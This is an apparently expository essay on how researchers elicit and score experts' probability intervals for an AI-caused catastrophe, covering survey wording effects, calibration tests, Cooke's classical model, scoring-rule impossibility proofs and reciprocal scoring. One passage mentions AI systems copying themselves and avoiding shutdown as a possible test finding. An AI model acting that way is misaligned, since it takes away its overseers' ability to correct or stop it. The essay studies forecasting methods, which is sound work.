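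The gap was larger between tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The forecast for occupations should therefore have been no later than the one for tasks, by the rule for broader events.

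The same gap appeared in other years. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers in the 2016 survey gave an average forecast of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists other differences between the two questions as possible causes of the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of one of the hardest jobs to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The gap therefore shows that a forecast can depend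 heavily on what comes before the question, but it does not prove that the researchers held contradictory beliefs.

Three questions about human extinction, each put to a different random group of researchers, gave closer results. When asked about "future AI advances" in general, 47% put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. The share was 51% when the question was about humans failing to control AI systems, and 41% for a third version. Failure to control AI is only one way it could cause the outcome, so the probabilities for that question should have been lower than for the general one, if anything. But the four-point gap could be due to chance, since only about 1,300 researchers answered the general question and 660 answered the one about control.

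All these people gave single probabilities, so the surveys do not show whether intervals depend as much on wording. A researcher could test this by asking our expert for the year in which the chance of the disaster reaches 10%. Her upper probability is already 12% by 2050 and her lower probability is still 2% by 2100, so a consistent answer would run from some year before 2050 to some year after 2100, or never. An answer of "between 2060 and 2090" looks reasonable by itself but would contradict both of her intervals.

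### Should experts see their contradictions?

The best reason to show an expert her inconsistent answers is that only she knows what she meant. The expert who gave 3% to 10% by 2035 and 1% to 12% by 2050 could become consistent by either lowering the first 3% to 1% or raising the second 1% to 3%. The second correction implies three times as much risk at the low end, and we can't tell from her answers which is right. AI Impacts dropped the contradictory answers in its survey, which is reasonable with thousands of respondents, but a panel of 12 experts loses much more when it drops one.

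Showing an expert her contradictions can also cause problems. She may change whichever number is easiest to change, accept a correction that the researcher suggests, or widen her intervals to avoid further objections. Once she has corrected her answers, we can no longer use their agreement to judge how noisy her first answers were.

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by saving the expert's first answers before showing her anything. The researcher then tells her which rule two of her answers break, without proposing a new number, and asks which answer she wants to change and why. She should be free to change neither. If the report gives both the original and the revised intervals, readers can see whether she fixed a typing error or moved her lower probability from 3% to 1% to satisfy a rule of arithmetic.

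One failure shouldn't disqualify an expert. Halevy and colleagues found that many people's choices violated even very broad theories of rational choice in some decisions but not in others. An expert may likewise be consistent about the next ten years but confused about the end of the century, and the intervals for the next ten years would still be worth having.

### Consistent and wrong

Counting failed checks is a poor way to rank experts, because wide intervals pass some checks more easily. Someone who gives a single probability for each of three exclusive outcomes must make them add up to exactly 100%. Our expert's lower probabilities add up to 82% and her upper ones to 120%, so she could change several of them by a few points and still pass the sum rules.

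An expert could pass every logical check by answering "0% to 100%" for every event whose outcome is uncertain. The complement of that interval is the same interval, neither end falls when the date is moved later, and the lower probabilities add up to zero. She would also give the same answer on every repetition and under every wording, yet the researcher would learn nothing about AI from her. Only the check for strategic answers would flag her, and it cannot distinguish a strategic expert from one who honestly has no idea.

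Precise answers can also be consistent but wrong. If one expert gives a 100% chance that AI systems will cause a disaster by 2030 and by every later date, and another gives 0% for all the same dates, each expert's answers are consistent, but at least one expert is wrong.

This also happens with honest answers. Nearly all the exam students put the maths marks in the right order, but they greatly overestimated how many candidates had low marks.

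## Can an interval be calibrated, and can a score reward it?

The researchers had the real marks, so they could tell that the exam students were wrong. Comparing forecasts with outcomes in this way tests calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls any finite set of forecasts calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 60%, 60 of them should happen.

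Errors can cancel out in such a sum. Suppose a forecaster gives 100% to an event that does not happen and 0% to one that does. Her probabilities add up to one and one event happened, so she is calibrated on the pair, even though both forecasts were completely wrong. Many researchers therefore check calibration separately for each group of events given the same probability. Höltgen argues that this is too narrow, and that a decision-maker needs forecasts to be calibrated on every group of events that matter equally to her. An insurer that pays $1 million for each small AI accident only needs to know how many there will be. If it also pays $100 million for each large one, its forecasts of large accidents must be calibrated too, because an error there would cost far more.

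For intervals to be calibrated, the number of events that happen must lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. Suppose an expert answers "10% to 30%" to 20 yes-or-no questions about AI, and all 20 are later resolved. Her lower probabilities add up to 2 and her upper ones to 6, so between 2 and 6 of the events should happen. The table compares her with two other experts, each of whom also gives the same interval for every question.

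| Interval for all 20 questions | Events that should happen | If 3 happen | If 8 happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 2 to 6 | Passes | Fails |
| 14% to 16% | 2.8 to 3.2 | Passes | Fails |
| 0% to 100% | 0 to 20 | Passes | Passes |

With only twenty questions, an expert could fail this test without having made a mistake. If the events were independent and each really had a 30% chance, 8 or more of them would happen 23% of the time. With 200 questions, the same share or more (at least 80 events) would happen less than 1% of the time, so it would be much stronger evidence of a mistake.

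The test is also unfair to people who give low probabilities. If our expert gave "2% to 20%" to each of 20 questions, her lower probabilities would add up to 0.4, and she would fail if none of the events happened. But if every event had a 2% chance, there would be a 67% chance that none happened. A researcher should therefore fail an expert only when the result would be unlikely at every probability in her interval.

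As Höltgen notes, someone who always answers "0% to 100%" always passes. A researcher who wants useful answers must also reward narrow intervals, by an amount that depends on what the user of the forecasts wants. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose a way to measure this for AI programs that sort images or records into classes and may name more than one possible class. The user sees examples from a precise program and a more cautious one, and says which program she prefers. From her choices, they work out how much she values a correct answer naming two classes relative to a correct answer naming one. With a simulated user who valued the two-class answer at 60% of the one-class answer, no step needed more than 12 examples, but they have not yet tried the procedure on people.

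An expert can give narrow, calibrated intervals while knowing little about each question. If about 20% of the questions on such lists usually turn out "yes", an expert could answer "10% to 30%" every time without reading them. To detect this, a researcher would have to check whether the expert gives higher intervals to events that happen than to those that don't.

### How many cases a rare event needs

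Testing a very low upper probability takes many more questions. Suppose n independent cases pass without a disaster, and each had the same probability p of one. The chance of that record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians usually take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

If the true probability were any higher, the chance of seeing no disasters would be less than 5%. The next table shows how many disaster-free cases it would take to support different upper probabilities.

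| Upper probability | Cases without a disaster |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

One disaster among the cases would raise the number needed for 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

The cases can concern different events. An expert could answer "below 0.1%" to 3,000 different questions, and the record would still test whether she uses very low probabilities correctly. At three minutes a question, this would take her 150 hours. The questions would also have to be independent of one another. Questions about 3,000 companies using the same AI model would not be independent, because a flaw in the model could affect all the companies at once.

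Testing our expert's upper probability of 20% would take only 14 cases, but each case would have to be something like another run of the twenty-first century. Past years without an AI disaster are poor substitutes. AI systems in 2015 could do far less than today's, so the lack of a disaster that year is weak evidence about the risk in 2050. And nobody could ever observe a year in which humans were already extinct.

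### Test questions and Cooke's model

A researcher who cannot observe many AI disasters can still test experts on other questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out the best-known method, the "classical model", in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer test questions about quantities in their field. The researcher knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For an AI panel, a question might be how many of 500 programming problems a particular model solved in an unpublished test.

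For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 95% chance of being below the high value. If she is calibrated, then on average over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value once, between the low and middle values nine times, between the middle and high values nine times, and above the high value once.

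Cooke measures how far her results differ from this pattern. Write s for the share of true answers in each of the four groups and p for the share that should be there (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). Then

D = the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four groups.

Her statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. For n questions, Cooke calculates it as the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2nD. An expert whose 20 true answers split 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets 0.62. One whose answers split 5, 5, 5 and 5 gets about 0.0001, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

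The other part of the score measures how tightly the expert's values concentrate her probability, compared with spreading it evenly over the range of plausible answers. This is called her informativeness. Cooke multiplies the two parts to get her weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Suppose the expert with the 5, 5, 5, 5 split is twice as informative as the other. Even without a cutoff, her weight would be less than one two-thousandth of the other's, so her narrow ranges could not make up for her overconfidence. The researcher then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

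Some evidence suggests that this works. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), reanalysed 33 professional studies. They calculated the experts' weights from 80% of each study's test questions and judged the combined forecasts on the rest. This avoided a problem Robert Clemen had criticised in earlier comparisons, which used the same questions to choose the weights and to judge the result. On a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, the weighted forecasts beat a simple average of the experts in 26 studies. But the gain came from informativeness, which was roughly double that of the simple average, while statistical accuracy was about a quarter lower. For a question about disasters, where overconfidence could do serious harm, a reader might reasonably prefer the simple average.

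Cooke's ranges are credible intervals for quantities, so his formula cannot score our expert's "2% to 20%", which is a range for a probability. A researcher could instead give her yes-or-no questions, check whether her intervals are calibrated, and use the result to set her weight on the panel.

Such a weight assumes that skill on test questions carries over to questions about catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critic at Metaculus about whether it does. General habits could well carry over. An expert whose 90% ranges for next year's benchmark results contain the true value only half the time is probably overconfident about 2100 too. If she claims otherwise, she would need to explain why.

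Knowledge is less likely to carry over. An AI researcher who predicts benchmark scores well has shown that she knows how fast AI systems improve. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether developers can control systems far more capable than any they have tested, and she could be right about the scores for ten years without learning whether they can. Most test questions also have probabilities between 10% and 90%, so her answers reveal little about how she uses numbers like 0.1%.

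Suppose our expert and a colleague who puts the disaster at "0.1% to 0.5%" do equally well on 200 test questions. Cooke's method would give them similar weights, although the bottom of her interval is four times the top of the colleague's. Their test results would not help a government choose between them. A researcher could check whether the experts who do best on questions about the next year also do best on questions about the next five, and whether people who predict capabilities well also predict accidents well. But these checks would not show whether skill at predicting ordinary accidents extends to catastrophes. Test results are therefore a better reason to discount an overconfident expert than to trust an accurate one about catastrophes.

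### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest interval

Calibration is judged over many questions, whereas a proper scoring rule scores each answer. A rule is strictly proper if an expert gets her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Many such rules exist for single probabilities. In *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that none exists for intervals if the score is a real number and changes continuously with the report. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue against the philosopher Jim Joyce, who held that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and also that they should be imprecise.

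The idea of the proof needs no advanced mathematics. A scoring rule gives our expert one score if the disaster happens and another if it does not, and both depend only on the two ends of the interval she reports. Suppose two different reports get the same score if the disaster happens. One of them, call it A, must then score at least as high as the other, B, if it does not. An expert whose true interval is B does at least as well by reporting A, so the rule is not strictly proper. A strictly proper rule must therefore give every possible report a different score if the disaster happens.

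Under a continuous rule, if the report changes in tiny steps from "2% to 20%" to "10% to 20%", then to "10% to 12%", then to "2% to 12%" and finally back to "2% to 20%", the payment for a disaster changes without jumps and ends where it began. If the payment rises along the way, it must come down again, so two different reports pay the same if the disaster happens. No continuous rule can therefore be strictly proper.

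The argument does not apply to single probabilities, because these lie on a line. The payment if a disaster occurs can rise all the way from a report of 0% to a report of 100%, and no other path connects the two reports. The proof holds whatever the expert's attitude to ambiguity, because it assumes only that she does not strictly prefer one report to another that always pays at least as much.

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses a stricter definition of honesty and reaches a stronger conclusion. Every member of the expert's inner committee must agree that the truthful report is at least as good as any other. A rule that meets this condition has to pay the same whatever the expert reports. Suppose a member gives the disaster a 5% probability. She could belong to an expert whose interval is 2% to 20% or to one whose interval is 1% to 12%. She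 must find each expert's truthful report at least as good as the other's, so she must expect the same payment from both. This holds for every probability from 2% to 12%, and two reports can have the same expected payment across that range only if they pay the same amounts whether or not the disaster happens.

One way around this is to change the question. In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues ask the expert which single forecasts at least one member of her committee would choose under an ordinary strictly proper rule. For our expert, these are exactly the forecasts from 2% to 20%, whichever strictly proper rule the researcher uses. The method also recovers sets with gaps, such as "either about 2% or about 20%".

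But the rule scores only one forecast, so it gives her no reason to list the others carefully. If she considers only the worst case, she will also choose a single forecast. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Schervish and colleagues show that, under this score, her choice is the point in her interval nearest to 50%. For our expert that is 20%, the same as under the logarithmic score.

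Paying experts in bets on partly known urns avoids the theorem because the reward in a given outcome is no longer a single amount. If the disaster happens, an expert may hold a bet on red whose chance of winning is known only to lie between 2% and 20%. The researcher can then adjust both ends of that range according to both ends of the interval the expert reports.

### Drawing the decision rule at random

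Singh and colleagues keep ordinary payments but involve the person who will use the forecast. A government that receives "2% to 20%" needs an aggregation rule, a way of turning the interval into a decision. It might average the expected results at the two ends, or consider only the worse one. In their scheme, the government tells the expert its rule before she reports, then pays her a fixed fee plus a share of the benefit it gets from its decision.

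If she knows the exact rule, she still has no need to report an interval. For example, if the government gives equal weight to both ends, reporting "11%" would lead to the same decision and the same payment. Singh and colleagues prove that no announced rule that respects the committee's unanimous preferences makes honesty uniquely best.

They solve this by having the government draw the rule at random after the report. The expert knows only how likely each rule is. For a single event, the draw can be a weight w for the lower probability, and the government then acts on

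w × reported lower probability + (1 − w) × reported upper probability.

The next table gives the probability the government would act on after three reports by our expert.

| Weight on the lower probability | "2% to 20%" | "5% to 17%" | "11%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 15.5% | 14% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 6.5% | 8% | 11% |
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 11% |

Suppose she applies the weight the government draws to her own uncertainty. If it draws 0.75, she regards 6.5% as the right probability and wants the government to act on it. Only the truthful report gives her the probability she wants in every row. A report of "11%" does so when the weight is 0.5, but loses money in expectation at every other weight. Singh and colleagues prove that telling the truth is the single best policy if every weight has some chance of being drawn, so the weight must be drawn at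 random.

An expert may lose little by lying about her interval. Suppose the government chooses a level of preparation between 0 and 1, and the expert receives €100 minus €100 times the squared difference between that level and the outcome. If all weights are equally likely, reporting "5% to 17%" costs her an average of 3 cents, and hiding the whole interval by reporting "11%" costs her an average of 27 cents.

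The hardest condition for her to accept is that she must judge her own uncertainty by whatever weight the government draws. An expert with no weights for her committee has to adopt someone else's, which people who dislike unknown odds will not naturally do. If our expert applies her own α of 0.8 to these payments, she puts 80% of the weight on the worse case, which here is the upper probability of the disaster. She then does best if the government acts on 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4% whatever weight it draws, so she reports a single probability of 16.4%. Someone with an α of 1 would report 20%, and both would appear to have no doubt about the risk.

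She must also trust that the draw is fair and accept pay that depends on the government's results. If the scheme applies to a real decision, the public must accept a policy that depends partly on a lottery. The government could use the draw only to calculate her payment, but then she is no longer paid for the decision she is advising on.

The proof also needs a decision that changes with every change in the probability, such as how much to spend. Singh and colleagues describe a government choosing from a finite list of actions. If the only choice is whether to fund a safety programme, every probability above some threshold leads to the same action, so the expert can exaggerate within that range without penalty. Lopes de Souza and colleagues describe the work as mainly theoretical and say it does not provide a fully operational protocol. Because the payment depends on whether the disaster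 happens, the scheme would not work for our expert's question before 2100 even if she accepted every other condition.

### Scores for ranges of years or amounts

Researchers can still reward ranges for quantities despite the impossibility theorem, because a quantity has a single true value that can eventually be checked against the range. The interval score does this for credible intervals. It penalizes a 90% range by its width plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Suppose a forecaster's 90% range for when AI systems will first run a company unaided is 2030 to 2055. Her penalty is 25 if it happens in 2040, and 25 + 20 × 5 = 125 if it happens in 2060.

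The factor of 20 leads her to choose the right ends. Moving the upper end one year later always loses her one point, but gains her 20 if the event comes later still. The move improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of that is above 1 in 20, so she stops at the year where she sees a 5% chance that the event comes later. The same reasoning leaves a 5% chance that it comes before the lower end.

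Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, reward a different kind of range. A 90% credible interval may leave out some likely values and include unlikely ones, provided that they add up to 90%. Their rule instead gives the expert a reason to name the values she thinks most likely. It pays nothing if the truth is outside her range. If the truth is inside, it pays

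(1 − width of her range / width of the whole scale)ᵍ, where g = (1 − γ)/γ.

The researcher chooses γ, the minimum confidence the expert should have that her range contains the answer. On a scale of 100 years, a 25-year range that contains the answer earns 75% of the prize if γ is 0.5, and about 97% if γ is 0.9. Because widening the range reduces the prize less at the higher setting, the expert includes more years. Schlag and van der Weele show that a risk-neutral or risk-averse expert whose probabilities rise to a single peak and fall on either side will choose a range she is at least γ sure of. More risk-averse people may choose wider ranges, so a wide range can reflect caution about money as well as uncertainty.

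They illustrate the rule with an experiment in which 64 people guessed a number between 110 and 170 that another player had chosen. The average range in the first round was about 18 points wide. In the second round, 34 of the players had an extra incentive to choose high numbers. Their choices rose, and so did the ranges people gave for them. In both groups, the average range included the most common choice.

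These rules would suit questions about when a milestone will arrive or how many accidents will happen next year. They do not work for the probability of a disaster, because nobody ever observes that probability. The researcher can only score the range against the outcome, which is 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it does not. Under the interval score, someone who gives the disaster an 11% chance would answer "0% to 100%", because shrinking the range to 0% would save one point but carry an 11% chance of losing 20. Under the most-likely-interval rule with γ at 0.5, she would answer "0% to 0%", because that range earns the full prize if there is no disaster.

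## How can experts be motivated to be truthful when no answer will arrive?

The two-cursor screen stops rewarding honesty when nobody learns whether the event happened, because only the urn bets can then pay. If our expert used the screen truthfully for an AI disaster before 2100, she would probably end the session with a bet on or against the disaster, and nobody could tell her whether she had won.

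Once she realises this, her best answer no longer depends on what she believes about AI. A bet that never pays is worthless, so she should take the urn in every row by setting both cursors to zero. The researcher then records an interval of 0% to 100%. A colleague who was certain that no disaster would happen would do the same, because the bet against the disaster never pays either. On an ordinary choice list, both of them would switch to the lottery in the first row.

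The researcher could promise to settle the bets in 2100. The urn would have to pay on the same date, because if it paid tonight, our expert would prefer it just to get the money sooner. But her heirs would collect the prize, and few people will think hard about a question to win €20 for their heirs.

### What is money worth after a catastrophe?

Even if the promise to pay is reliable, comparing a bet with a lottery gives the wrong probability if the disaster changes what the prize is worth. Suppose someone believes that the disaster has a 10% chance of happening and that money would be worth a tenth as much after it. A bet that pays only if the disaster happens is worth 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of a normal prize. A lottery that pays the same prize on the same date with probability q, whether or not the disaster happens, is worth q × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.91q. The two are equally attractive when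 q is about 1.1%, so the method would put the person's probability at 1.1% instead of 10%.

In general, if p is her probability and v is the value of the prize after the disaster compared with its value otherwise, she is indifferent when

q = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

The table shows the lottery that people with three different beliefs would choose as a match.

| Value of the prize after the disaster | Believes 2% | Believes 10% | Believes 20% |
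|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 3.9% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| The same | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Half as much | 1.0% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| A tenth as much | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Money could be worth more after a disaster to someone who expected to survive it in poverty. After extinction it would be worth nothing, so everyone would value a bet that pays out on extinction the same as a lottery with a 0% chance of winning, however likely they thought extinction was.

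Asking about both the event and its opposite would not reveal the problem. The person who believes 10% would value a bet against the disaster the same as a lottery with a 0.9 / 0.91 = 98.9% chance of winning. Her two answers add up to 100%, so she looks like someone who believes the probability is exactly 1.1%. A researcher who knew v could correct her answer, but the researcher would have to guess v because it depends on life after an unprecedented event. If the researcher assumed a fifth instead of a tenth, the corrected probability would be 5.3%, about half of the 10% she believes.

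Paying the expert first would avoid the question of what money is worth after a disaster. A researcher could give her €100 today, on condition that her estate repays a larger sum in 2100 if there has been no disaster. But the terms she accepted would depend on how much she cares about her estate and whether she thinks anyone will collect the debt, as well as on how likely she thinks a disaster is.

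### Hypothetical bets

A researcher could instead ask the expert to imagine the bets. The expert might suppose that an infallible referee will announce tonight whether the disaster is coming, and that the prize is worth the same to her either way. If she can take these assumptions seriously, they remove both the delay and the problem that money may be worth less after a catastrophe.

Imagined bets keep much of the method's usefulness. Our expert still has to decide whether she would rather bet on the disaster or on drawing red from an urn with at least 2 red and 80 blue balls, which is a more definite question than how unsure she feels. The researcher can still compare her answers for different dates, or for an event and its opposite. With no prize at stake, the expert also has no reason to report a false 0% to improve her chance of winning.

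But without real bets, she has no financial reason to take care either, and she loses no money by distorting her answers. An expert who wants stricter regulation could choose as if her interval were 10% to 40%. Real bets would make this cost her money, but very little with a €20 prize. Removing payment may therefore affect effort more than honesty.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) compared scored and unscored forecasts in *Reciprocal Scoring*, which provides some indirect evidence on effort. They told 423 people that the five most accurate forecasters would each receive $100, and told another 433 that five people drawn at random would each receive $100. The unscored forecasts were less accurate, and the medians differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The median time spent was 37 minutes in the unscored group and 41 minutes in the scored group.

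Money may not explain the whole difference. The scored group also read that the study aimed to identify new "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, while the unscored group was asked to answer as if chatting with friends. Participants forecast quantities, such as the oil price, rather than choosing between bets.

### Questions that resolve sooner

Researchers can use real bets if they replace the distant question with a related one that will be answered sooner. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes an attempt to find such questions. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical about catastrophic risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by people at Open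 Philanthropy, which funded the project, and in the effective altruism community.

The two groups looked for "cruxes", questions that usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. A person cannot expect a crux to raise or lower her forecast on average, because she would then have changed it already. Suppose she gives the catastrophe a 10% chance, and would raise this to 14% if a certain test result appeared by 2030 and lower it to 6% if it did not. If she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, her average future forecast is still 10%. The question is informative because the two possible forecasts are far apart.

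One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress went by without one.

Even so, the institute expected one of its best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. The groups also needed different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about aligning AI systems with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. AI's near-term economic effects, though often discussed in this debate, were not a strong crux for either side.

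Discussion also did little to bring the sceptics and the concerned group together. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well. The institute recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so a more typical panel might change its forecasts more.

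The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a wider set of bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. Much of their dispute about 2100 was therefore about timing, which a question resolving in 2030 can only partly settle.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a formula for choosing such questions in advance. They take a panel's average forecast under each of a question's two possible answers, then divide the difference between those averages by the typical spread of forecasts under each answer. If the average forecast of a disaster would be 14% after one answer and 6% after the other, with a standard deviation of 4 points in both cases, the ratio is 2. A question about a baseball result would score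 about zero, because neither answer would change anyone's forecast. The formula favours questions whose answers would both change the panel's average forecast and bring its members' forecasts closer together.

Scoring an expert's answer in 2030 does not test her inference from that answer to 2100, however good the question is. Suppose our expert gives the dangerous test result exactly a 50% chance. Her interval for the disaster is 3% to 30% if the result appears and 1% to 10% if it does not. If one committee member is the most optimistic in both cases and another is the most pessimistic in both, her overall interval is 2% to 20%. A researcher could use bets to check her 50%. If the result then appeared, her interval would widen to 3% to 30%, and still no payment would depend on its accuracy.

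### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The researcher recruits people with strong records, divides them into two separate teams and asks everyone to predict the other team's median forecast. The closer a person's prediction is to that median, the more she earns. The researcher can pay everyone as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

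Rewarding experts for matching each other's answers might lead them to coordinate on a careless one. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If two of them will say zero, the third gains nothing by working harder. Matching is also the best choice if the other two will say 100 million or 500 million, so all three answers are equilibria, meaning that no one can do better by changing their answer alone.

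The careless equilibria disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person always works hard, and if everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer. Anna will then say 500 million, and the others can win only by giving the same answer. But the actual rule uses the other team's median, which one diligent person can barely influence. If 11 of the 12 people on a team are expected to answer zero, the best prediction of their median is still zero. So most of the team has to be diligent, or at least others have to believe that they are.

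In another model, which does not depend on Anna, each forecaster receives an independent clue about the true value, and the clues are right on average. Nobody has any other information, so a forecaster's own clue is her best estimate of both the truth and the other forecasters' average, and she can do no better than report it. A higher prize gives her a reason to work for a more precise clue.

This argument fails when people have both shared public information and private clues. Suppose published evidence supports a 4% chance of disaster, and an unpublished test result has raised one forecaster's estimate to 10%. If she thinks the other team has not seen the result, she earns most by reporting 4%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each member independently has a 10% chance of finding the result, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.5% for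 a team of 50, compared with 28% for a team of 12.

They also propose recruiting people whose records suggest they are not biased, having judges reward good written explanations to discourage laziness, and keeping team membership anonymous to prevent cheating.

### Two tests

Karger and colleagues compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring on questions whose answers would become known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, vaccinations, temperatures and the oil price. For each quantity they gave five values, ranging from one they thought had a 5% chance of being too high to one they thought had a 95% chance. These values give credible intervals for the quantities, not probability intervals.

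The people were randomly split into thirds. One third competed to be closest to the real outcomes, another competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the last was the unscored group. The table also includes the 17 superforecasters, who competed on the real outcomes. It shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is more accurate.

| Group | People | Middle value only | All five values |
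|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The group scored on outcomes and the group under reciprocal scoring were almost equally accurate on the middle value (p = 0.40), and both did better than the unscored group. On all five values, the group scored on outcomes did better than the group under reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03).

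That second difference is hard to interpret, because the measure adds up the squared distances of all five values from the truth. People can improve their expected score by moving all five values towards their average estimate, even though an honest range should be wider. The people scored on outcomes did give narrower ranges than those under reciprocal scoring. The gap between the group's median lowest and median highest values was smaller for eight of the ten questions and the same for the other two. Their better score may therefore reflect narrower ranges rather than better ones, so the experiment doesn't show which scoring rule gives more accurate ranges.

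The experiment also made it easy for participants to predict the panel's answers by estimating the true ones. Every question came with a link to past data, and participants knew that superforecasters would study such data. Someone predicting a panel's answer about an AI disaster has no series of past disasters to look up, and may learn more from the panel's earlier opinions.

The second study used questions that nobody could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies. They considered 11 single policies, such as a federal mask mandate, and two combinations. The forecasters worked alone for four days, then could discuss the questions within their own team for the rest of the two-week exercise.

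The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, and the median forecaster thought it would prevent about 48,000 deaths that year. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent none in 2020. The teams agreed less about the 25th percentile of lives saved, with a correlation of 0.60, and the 75th, with a correlation of 0.74. A shared ranking is weak evidence of accuracy, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports.

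In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who replied also said they had sometimes not given their exact beliefs, and they put the average difference at 15%. Four people said they thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they might have information that the other team lacked. These are the two situations in which the theory predicts that forecasters will report something other than their beliefs.

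### Does the rule reward shared mistakes?

Reciprocal scoring rewards two teams for making the same mistake, and penalises anyone who notices it and reports what they believe. Suppose everyone on both teams gives a disaster a 1% chance, except for one person who has good reasons to believe 10%. If she cannot persuade the others, she earns the full prize for reporting 1% and less for reporting 10%.

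The COVID-19 forecasters made a large shared mistake. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths. By the end of September 2021, the year's count had reached almost 317,000, already above the median forecaster's 95th percentile of 300,000. Scoring on outcomes might have produced the same errors, since people who wanted to be accurate could have been equally wrong. But forecasters would have lost money on these forecasts under outcome scoring, whereas reciprocal scoring paid people for being close to them.

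*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* concedes that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions, and calls scores based on it a "silver standard". It proposes pairing these scores with questions that resolve, for which forecasters would predict both an event and the other team's forecast of it. Researchers could later check how closely the second prediction matched the outcome. The paper also suggests comparing the results with those of outside experts, prediction markets and statistical models, and choosing teams with varied views.

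These checks are sensible for forecasts over the next few years, because an error about how AI systems behave in 2027 should show up in 2027. But they could all miss an error that affects only the chance of a catastrophe, particularly if the outside experts learned about the subject from the same people.

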